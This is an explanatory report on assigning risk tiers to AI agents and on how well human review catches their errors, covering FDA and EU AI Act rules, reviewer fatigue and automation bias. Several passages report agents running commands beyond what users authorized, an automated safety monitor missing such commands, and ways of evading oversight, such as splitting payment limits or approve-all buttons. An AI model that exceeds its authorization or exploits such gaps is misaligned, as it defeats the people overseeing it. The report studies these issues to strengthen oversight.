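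Fan and colleagues propose judging medical agents on six dimensions, including whether the process is reliable and whether a clinician can trace the evidence behind an answer. An agent that reaches the right diagnosis from the wrong patient's records would pass an accuracy test but fail one that checked its sources.

Models' ability to recognize tests is the problem that better evaluations have done least to solve. Testers can make simulated tools and data more realistic, since inconsistencies may reveal the test. But a more capable model will probably notice smaller inconsistencies, and AISI's 96% figure came from one of the newest models available. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI therefore supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by running auditing agents that look for misbehavior. Internal use and shadow deployments involve real work, so there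 is no simulation for the model to detect.

Repeating the same tasks also can't make up for testing too few different ones. A developer could run the wholesaler's 3,000 invoices a hundred times each and report 300,000 clean runs. But if the agent gives the same answer every time it processes a given invoice, the rule of three supports only a failure rate below one in 1,000, not one in 100,000. The wholesaler should therefore ask how many different invoices were tested.

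## Where to draw the lines between risk tiers for agents

How many different invoices are enough depends on what the agent can do with them. Three thousand may be plenty for an agent that can pay $50 at a time, but far too few for one that can empty the company's account. Regulators and companies sort products into risk tiers that set how much evidence and oversight each one needs, so they don't have to settle the question separately for every product. A dangerous agent placed in a low tier skips the trial that might have exposed it, while placing a harmless agent in a high tier delays it for months without making anyone safer.

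### What a boundary has to do

A boundary between risk tiers should separate products by the harm they could do. An outsider should be able to check which tier a product falls in before anything goes wrong, and the maker shouldn't be able to move it to a different tier by rewriting its description.

The aim of making a threshold easy to check conflicts with the aim of covering the right products. The proposed threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for frontier models is fairly easy to check and hard to argue around, but it doesn't measure what an agent can do. A rule for "any agent that could cause serious harm" would cover the right products, but developers and regulators would keep arguing about which products those are.

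The extra evidence also has to be worth its cost, as with the trial of the hospital's medication agent. If one agent in ten is bad, a $12,000 trial that catches every bad one pays for itself only if a bad agent would do more than $120,000 of damage, so the line should be at roughly that amount. If the trial caught only half of the bad agents, the line should move up to $240,000.

### Intended use

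US medical device law relies mostly on intended use. FDA regulations define this as the maker's objective intent, which the agency can infer from the product's label, advertising and design. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides by an FDA official, shows how much can depend on intended use. The FDA does not actively regulate low-risk products for general wellness, so an app that coaches people to sleep better may not need review. If the maker advertised the same app as a treatment for insomnia, that policy would no longer cover it.

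This works well for a product with one clear purpose, such as a hip implant, because the tests can cover that purpose. A company that wants to make a medical claim has to produce evidence for it.

Users of a general-purpose agent choose its purpose with each instruction. A developer can honestly sell an agent as an office assistant, and a nurse can then ask it to email a pharmacy about a patient's insulin. Nearly every general-purpose agent would be a medical device if the FDA treated all foreseeable uses as intended, and almost none would be if it counted only the uses that developers advertise. Even when a product has a medical purpose, its use can change during a conversation. Innolitics explains that the FDA is considering how to assess long conversations because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions for the patient.

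Intended use is a better basis for assigning risk tiers to installed agents than to the models inside them. A model's developer may not know what its customers use it for, but a wholesaler that installs an agent to pay invoices knows what that agent is for.

### The FDA's grid

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices offers a different way to sort them. It rates each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the function acts, for which Crowell & Moring lists four positions:

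- **Informational, non-directive:** the device gives a patient's risk of a future heart problem.
- **Informational, action-directing:** it strongly urges the patient to seek emergency care.
- **Action-taking, supervised:** it acts, for example by starting a set of clinical orders, under a health professional's supervision.
- **Action-taking, fully autonomous:** it does so alone.

The other scale is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency room visit, or on changing a dose of basal (long-acting) insulin, ranks high, even though the device only gives information in both cases. Among functions that take action, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

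Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices based on the probability and severity of harm. As supervision decreases, a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient, so the grid uses independence as a rough substitute for probability. An accurate program that acts alone may hurt fewer people than a less accurate one whose outputs a tired doctor approves. But nobody knows how accurate a new device is until it is tested, and the tier has to be set before then because it determines how much testing to do.

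Risk also depends on the user. Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output may carry a different risk for a generalist than for a specialist. Patients may need more protection than either because their limited medical knowledge makes errors harder to recognize, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is also considering ranking measurements and laboratory results higher on the risk scale. Although a blood-sugar reading doesn't recommend any action, users can't tell a wrong reading from a correct one by looking at it.

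The FDA has tried to keep makers from getting around the grid with clever wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and a maker can't reduce it by avoiding words like "recommend" or by adding "talk to your doctor". Crowell & Moring advises companies that thought their software was outside the FDA's jurisdiction to check again.

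The grid's main weakness is that a company could place its product on it correctly and still not know which application to file. Covington points out that the FDA has not mapped the grid to device Classes I to III or said how much scrutiny products in each region would get. Advice on basal insulin ranks high on the grid, yet UpDoc, the insulin app, reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The grid also doesn't settle whether a function is a medical device in the first place.

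The existing classes take some account of independence. Agler warns device makers that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs premarket approval. The grid might make such decisions more predictable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and health systems, called the grid's structure "a meaningful conceptual advance" but wants the FDA to refine it.

### The EU's list of uses

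The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Most of its requirements fall on the "high-risk" level, where providers must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. An AI system can reach this level as part of a product, such as many medical devices, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law. It can also get there through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

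- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The annex names particular uses within each area. Under employment, for example, it lists software that filters job applications, and under essential services it lists software that assesses a person's creditworthiness.

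Article 6(3) takes some of these systems back out if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
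- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that converts job applications to a standard format probably qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk tier. One that ranks the applicants does not, because a system that profiles individuals always stays high-risk. The provider makes this judgment itself and must document it before putting the system on the market.

The EU has postponed the start of most duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so nobody can yet say from experience whether the lines between risk tiers are in the right places.

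Annex III of the EU AI Act is a public list, so it is easy to consult, and a company that screens job applicants with software will find it hard to deny that the list covers it. But the list mostly covers uses that could lead to unfair or unsafe decisions about people, and classification depends little on how much an agent can do. An agent that ranks applicants for a café job is high-risk, while one that can delete a retailer's entire customer database usually isn't, because running an ordinary retailer's database is not on the list.

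### Levels of autonomy

Many researchers would sort agents by how much they do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, and an approver at Level 4, whom the agent involves only in certain situations, such as risky steps. At Level 5 the user just observes, with the ability to switch the agent off. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. This separation is useful for drawing tiers because a developer can give a very capable model little autonomy.

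*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. Its scale runs from a model that has no effect on what the program does next to an agent that writes and runs new code. The two scales can rank the same product differently. A coding agent that waits for a programmer to approve every change is near the top of the second scale, because it writes and runs code, but not at the top of the first.

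Engineers have rated the autonomy of surgical robots for years, so the field might seem a good place to look for official levels. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* puts 86% of cleared surgical robots at Level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control, and only 6% at Level 3, where the robot carries out a plan that a surgeon has approved. In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on applications for surgical robots. It covers topics such as control delays, precision of movement, cybersecurity and training, according to Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*.

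But the draft excludes autonomous robots, as Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) explains. It covers systems under a qualified practitioner's direct control or supervision, but not those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room. The FDA scheduled a workshop on both excluded kinds for December 2 and 3. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) says the workshop aims to improve understanding of users' experience and of how to weigh benefits and risks. Terminology was on the agenda, so the agency apparently hasn't settled on what to call these machines.

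A single product can also have several levels at once. Agler's slides include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which moves a camera by itself to keep the surgeon's instrument in the center of the picture, but the surgeon still does the cutting. An average for the whole robot would be meaningless, so it is better to rate each function separately, as the FDA's grid does.

High autonomy can make a system safer. An implanted defibrillator detects an abnormal heart rhythm and corrects it without anyone's approval, and making it wait for a doctor could kill the patient. The device needs strong evidence behind it because a failure can be fatal, and its level of autonomy doesn't measure how severe a failure would be.

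### When human review lowers the tier

The grid, Article 6(3) and the user-role scale all treat a system more leniently if a person checks its work. US law goes further for some medical software and doesn't count it as a device at all. Congress created this exemption for "clinical decision support" in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Agler lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

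- It doesn't acquire or process medical images or signals from the body.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for them.

A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the test result and guideline behind the suggestion can qualify if it advises a doctor, but not if it advises a patient directly.

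In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In the January 2026 revision, the agency says it does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is sensible in one respect, because the old policy gave makers a reason to add a second, worse option.

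There are serious objections to it, though. A doctor who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with. Agler calls automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, "well-documented across healthcare AI". The explanation on the screen may not be the real basis for the answer, since a language model can cite the right guideline and still give a dose that doesn't follow from it. Makers also decide for themselves whether they qualify, so the FDA may first hear of a product from a complaint.

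The exemption also accounts poorly for severity. None of its four conditions concerns how much harm a wrong recommendation could do, although the law lets the FDA regulate an exempt product after finding that serious harm is reasonably likely. It would be safer to let human review lower a product by one tier instead of removing it from the tiers altogether. Even that reduction is justified only to the extent that reviewers catch errors.

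### Criteria for agents

These schemes were not designed for software that can log in to a company's bank account. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, suits such agents better because it treats autonomy as only one of several risk factors. Others include an agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions can be reversed.

**Permissions** are the best first basis for separating tiers, because an auditor can read them in the settings and they don't depend on how the model behaves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it can access, what it may infer, the tools it can use and the actions it may take. Traditional access control covers only the data. If two agents can read a list of suppliers' bank accounts but only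 one can change it, that one belongs in a much higher tier.

**The largest possible loss** depends on those permissions, the agent's speed, and how long people take to notice an error. The wholesaler's agent can pay up to $25,000 a day during limited deployment. If an unpaid supplier takes 60 days to complain, the worst case is a loss of $1.5 million. If a clerk checks the payments against suppliers' statements every week, the worst case falls to $175,000. The trial pays for itself if a bad agent would lose at least $120,000, so it would still be worthwhile if such an agent's losses came close to that $175,000 maximum.

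Speed alone therefore doesn't justify a higher tier. An agent that reformats a thousand spreadsheets a minute is harmless if the originals are safe, while a slow agent can do a lot of damage if nobody checks its work until the end of the year.

Companies can easily overstate how reversible an agent's actions are. A deleted database is recoverable only if the backup works, and many companies discover that theirs doesn't when they first need it. A company should count a type of action as reversible only after it has reversed one in a drill. It should also ask how long the reversal takes, since a hospital can't wait three days for its medication records.

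Risk tiers should account for **the number of people affected** separately from financial loss. A faulty website update that exposes 100,000 home addresses may cost the shop little, but the customers never chose the agent and couldn't supervise it. Harm to outsiders should generally put an agent in a higher tier than the same harm to the company that deployed it.

Averaging the criteria into one score can hide the worst danger. Suppose a company rates an agent's risk from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the agent gets 5 for irreversible harm and 1 for everything else. Its average is about 1.7, which looks very safe. The company should base the tier on the most serious harm the agent's permissions allow, and use the other ratings to decide which tests to run.

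### Four agents under each scheme

Four example agents show the differences. One drafts emails for its user to send. Another changes a shop's live website without waiting for approval. A third, used by a wholesaler, pays invoices of up to $500 and leaves larger ones to a clerk. A fourth adjusts a patient's insulin dose within limits a clinician has set, and the patient injects that dose.

The FDA's grid covers only medical devices, so the ratings for the other three agents extend the same idea. The autonomy levels are those based on the user's role.

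| Agent | FDA's grid | EU AI Act | Autonomy level | Largest harm its permissions allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts emails | Low: informational, limited consequences | Usually not high-risk | 1 or 2 | Low: nothing leaves until the user sends it |
| Changes a live website | High: fully autonomous, possibly severe consequences | Usually not high-risk | 5 | High: one bad update reaches every customer |
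| Pays invoices | Middle: fully autonomous, but payment limits reduce the consequences | Not high-risk | 4 | Middle: payments may be unrecoverable, but the total is limited |
| Adjusts insulin | High: action-directing, severe consequences | High-risk, as a medical device | 4 or 5 | High: an overdose can kill |

The schemes agree about the email agent, as long as it handles only ordinary letters. They disagree most about the website agent, which has the highest level of autonomy but usually no high-risk duties under the EU's law. The better answer depends on the website. Light requirements are reasonable if it only shows a shop's opening hours, but the agent needs far more evidence if 100,000 people use the site to order medicine. The number of people affected reliably separates these two cases, unlike the list of uses or the level of autonomy.

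The invoice and insulin agents can have the same autonomy level, although a wrong payment costs at most $500 and a wrong dose can be fatal. The insulin agent's level also depends on whether its user is the patient or the clinician, which a scale built around one user doesn't specify. The patient decides whether to inject each dose, so the patient is an approver. The clinician who set the limits hears about the case only when something goes wrong, so the clinician is closer to an observer.

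The clinician's limits affect the largest-harm test too. A tight maximum dose could move the insulin agent down a tier, just as a payment limit does for the invoice agent. But the right maximum differs from patient to patient, so an auditor can't check it as easily as a $500 limit.

### How makers could game the lines

A maker can get around both intended use and the grid by splitting a product into parts. Suppose a company sells one program that gives each patient a risk score and another that orders treatment whenever the score passes 80. The first program looks informational, and the second looks like a simple office tool. Once a hospital connects them, the combination needs its own tier, just as merged email and payment agents need their own tests.

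Under the EU's law, providers may be tempted to call their software "preparatory" to keep it out of the high-risk tier. A provider could say that its software only summarizes job applications before a manager reads them. But if the manager reads only the summaries, the software strongly influences who gets an interview. Regulators could test this by asking how often managers open the original applications.

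Autonomy levels are probably the easiest to game, because a developer can lower an agent's level just by adding an approval button. An agent can prepare 400 payments and show a clerk one button marked "approve all". The clerk then counts as an approver instead of an observer, but the payments are no safer unless the clerk examines them. The decision-support exemption has a similar weakness. A maker can attach ten pages of references to each recommendation so that a doctor can technically review its basis, even though a two-minute appointment leaves no time to read them.

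Limits on losses are harder to evade through wording, but companies and agents can still evade them by splitting amounts. An agent that can't pay a $5,000 invoice can pay ten invoices of $500, and a company that wants to avoid testing an agent with a $250,000 daily limit can run ten agents with limits of $25,000 each. The limit should therefore apply to the combined amount that all agents can draw from a bank account.

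The company using the agent also has reasons to cheat. A manager in a hurry may widen an agent's permissions after its trial, or give it an employee's password so that the payment software treats it as a person. The wholesaler can prevent much of this by giving each agent its own login and having the payment software reject any permission above the agent's approved tier. A manager who wants a higher limit must then get the agent approved for a higher tier, with the evidence that tier requires.

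## What mandatory human review adds

Under several of these schemes, the wholesaler could move its invoice agent to a lower tier by having a clerk approve every payment. Researchers have tested how well human reviewers catch AI errors in medicine and software development, and in some experiments the reviewers missed most of the errors.

### The case for requiring a person

The best reason to require a reviewer is that a person may know something the agent doesn't. For example, a clerk who took a supplier's call yesterday may know that half of the delivery arrived broken, although the invoice is for the full amount. The agent couldn't learn this from the invoice, no matter how good it is at reading invoices.

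Software that checks agents has the same gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's computer, and a second model can check risky commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this check let through 17% of 52 real commands that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When a user asks the agent to "clean up" a project, for example, the checking model has to infer whether that includes overwriting the project's history, which the user already knows.

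A person can also answer for a decision. If the wholesaler refuses to pay a supplier, the supplier can ask the clerk who approved the refusal to explain it, and can complain to a manager if the explanation is poor. Clerks who expect such questions have a reason to check each refusal carefully.

People can also stop an agent for reasons that nobody thought to put in its rules. A clerk who hears that criminals have taken over a supplier's email can halt payments to that supplier the same morning.

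### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

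- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

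According to an annotated copy of *Article 14*, the article takes effect with the other Annex III duties in December 2027, but not until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to comply or who exactly the overseer is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. An experiment is needed to find out whether anyone would press a stop button in time, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

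### Approval, sampling and interruption

A company could try to satisfy a review requirement in three ways. The first is to have a reviewer approve each action in advance, which prevents harm if the reviewer notices the mistake. But the reviewer then has to make as many decisions as the agent, and the agent has to wait for each one.

An organization could instead have someone review a sample of the agent's finished work. This comes too late to prevent the mistakes in the sample, but the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each case and learn what kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

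Mandatory review could also mean giving someone the authority to interrupt the agent and otherwise letting it run. This takes the least time, but it depends on somebody noticing the trouble. Stopping the agent can also cause damage. If it is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, an abrupt stop may leave some customers in both databases and others in neither. This is why it matters that Article 14 refers to halting in a "safe state".

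The wholesaler could use all three. A clerk could approve payments above $500, an auditor could check a sample of the smaller ones every week, and the finance manager could freeze the account at any time.

### What approval catches and what it blocks

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share *e* of its actions. Reviewers catch a share *d* of the mistakes and wrongly block a share *f* of the correct actions. Then, as shares of all actions:

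- mistakes that get through = *e*(1 − *d*)
- correct actions blocked = (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, with *e* = 2%, *d* = 60% and *f* = 1%. It makes 200 mistakes, of which reviewers catch 120 and miss 80. They also block 98 of the 9,800 correct actions, so nearly half of the 218 actions they block are correct.

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a mistake costs $200, a wrongly blocked action costs $10 in extra work and each review costs 50 cents of a clerk's time, the reviewers save $24,000 and cost about $6,000. If the developer then improves the agent until it errs once in 1,000 actions, the reviewers catch 6 of its 10 mistakes and save $1,200, but they still cost about $6,000. Requiring human approval for every action gets harder to justify as an agent improves, unless one of those six mistakes would have been extremely expensive.

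Sampling also depends on *d*. If an auditor checks 500 of the original 10,000 actions, about 10 will contain mistakes. An auditor who catches 60% of them will find 6 and report an error rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 2%.

*d* is fixed in the formula, but the same reviewer can catch most mistakes in the morning and very few by the end of the day.

### How volume wears reviewers down

In the largest test of people approving an agent's actions, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 143 of 1,053 professional testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring, then replaced one ordinary permission request partway through each session with the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a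 session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

If reviewers caught 13.6% of the 200 mistakes in the example, they would let through about 173, and if they caught 5%, they would let through 190.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also used the study to justify switching most individual and team users from manual approval to the automated check. Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This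 evidence is weaker because a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may work on different things.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier article. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well users review requests, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A more useful comparison is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users know what they want. They are much less likely to know whether each of dozens of commands is safe. Developers of agents should probably ask people to review fewer, larger decisions.

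Volume has a similar effect on whole companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product, had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

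| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently could read only a fixed number closely and approved the rest.

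The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is the best evidence that the lighter review did no harm. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught much. But developers usually reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues warn that the measure misses defects and hard-to-maintain code. The company was also an unusually enthusiastic user of AI, so results may differ elsewhere.

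*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source projects for AI research, human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI. For the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. When people do review AI-written code, they may put more work into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

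### Trust and time pressure

Reviewers also relax when an agent is usually right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. A more accurate agent can therefore lower *d* as well as *e*. Suppose the wholesaler replaces an agent that errs 2% of the time with one that errs 1% of the time, and the clerks relax so much that they catch 20% of mistakes instead of 60%. In 10,000 payments, 80 mistakes get through with either agent.

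Dratsch and colleagues measured how misplaced trust in AI affects radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The errors were made up for the experiment, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 would be a terrible record for a real product. But an agent that works well for months before it fails gives people more reason to trust it than 10 correct suggestions do.

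Training doesn't reliably solve this. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which for half of the physicians contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Physicians offered the unaltered recommendations chose the right top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered the altered ones. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

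These physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Workplace reviewers usually have much less time. A clerk who has to release 400 payments in an hour has nine seconds for each, which is barely enough to open the invoice, let alone compare it with the delivery note.

Explanations may not help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A good explanation can help a reviewer who checks it against the evidence, but one that only sounds convincing may make the reviewer's judgment worse.

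### Shared blind spots

A second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this argument about doctors and language models and proposes that health systems audit how often both make mistakes on the same patients.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only 6 of those 116. Adding a human approver to the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

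The same problem limits the EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. If two reviewers each catch 60% of mistakes, independently of each other, together they catch 84%, and only 32 of the 200 mistakes in the example get through. If the second reviewer misses exactly the mistakes the first missed, 80 still get through. Two officers looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same error. It would be better to give the second officer different evidence, such as the person's identity documents.

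*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) estimated how much, at most, people could add to AI judgments. The AI was wrong and the humans were right on only 8.9% of items, so always choosing the right answer when they disagreed would have improved accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The paper's simple method, which chose between the two answers according to their confidence, improved it by 0.4 percentage points.

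### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the largest body of experiments on people working with AI, 106 in all, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the person and the AI was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, much as a clerk approves an agent's payments.

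The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than leaving the AI to it. One of the pooled experiments shows the contrast with the same setup and two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
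| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know more about a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who could hardly tell fake hotel reviews from real ones did not know enough to correct software that could tell them apart.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had also tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI divided the work than where both did all of it. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, so the exact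 numbers deserve some caution.

Trials with doctors fit this pattern, though less clearly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, with 70 physicians, of an AI system designed for collaboration. The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they consulted the AI after writing their own answers and 85% if they saw its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), but the researchers graded only 30 of its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

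Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI's supposedly independent opinion leaned toward the physician's answers when it had already seen them, even though it was told to analyze the case first. People presumably do the same, so a reviewer who must give an independent opinion shouldn't see the agent's answer before giving it. In this trial, though, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first made better decisions about the diagnosis and next steps, probably because the AI was usually right.

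These averages don't settle whether to require a reviewer, because they count a small mistake and a catastrophic one alike. Suppose a clerk wrongly blocks 98 good payments at a cost of $10 each and catches a single fraud of $50,000. The clerk's review makes decisions less accurate but saves the company about $49,000. But people may be no better at catching the catastrophic errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35,613 judgments that 416 people made on safety-related tasks. With the forms of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. A company that measures only accuracy could mistake that rise for better oversight.

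### Using reviewers where they help

The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography*. The software marked suspicious spots, and a radiologist decided which ones mattered.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women whose screening had looked normal but who later developed cancer. The software marked an average of 2.8 spots per woman. With its help, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also wanted to recall 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

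This trade looks fair in a test where a quarter of the women have cancer, but less so in a screening program where 5 in 1,000 do. For every 2,000 women screened, the same changes would lead to one more cancer found and about 140 more healthy women recalled. Real screening would differ, because these cancers were unusually hard to detect and radiologists behave differently in a test. But the example shows why people reviewing for rare errors need to keep false alarms low.

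*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

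Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

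This is the strongest evidence in favor of human review with AI, because it comes from ordinary screening and measures cancers that everyone missed. But it doesn't show that the radiologists were necessary, since no group was screened by AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. It does show that a program can cut the amount of human review nearly in half without finding fewer cancers, if it directs the remaining review to the right cases.

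The wholesaler could do something similar by sending payments to new suppliers and payments of unusual amounts to two clerks, and routine payments to one clerk or none. It shouldn't sort payments only by the agent's confidence, which may be high even when the agent has misread an invoice. Fixed rules about amounts and suppliers are a useful second way to sort them.

### Review in name only

A reviewer who doesn't examine the work adds only a signature and a delay. McClune cites a September report by *404 Media* that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. OpenAI presumably wanted human judgment, and every grade would have been recorded as human until somebody looked into it. A clerk with too many payments to approve faces the same temptation, although the contractors weren't approving actions that affected customers.

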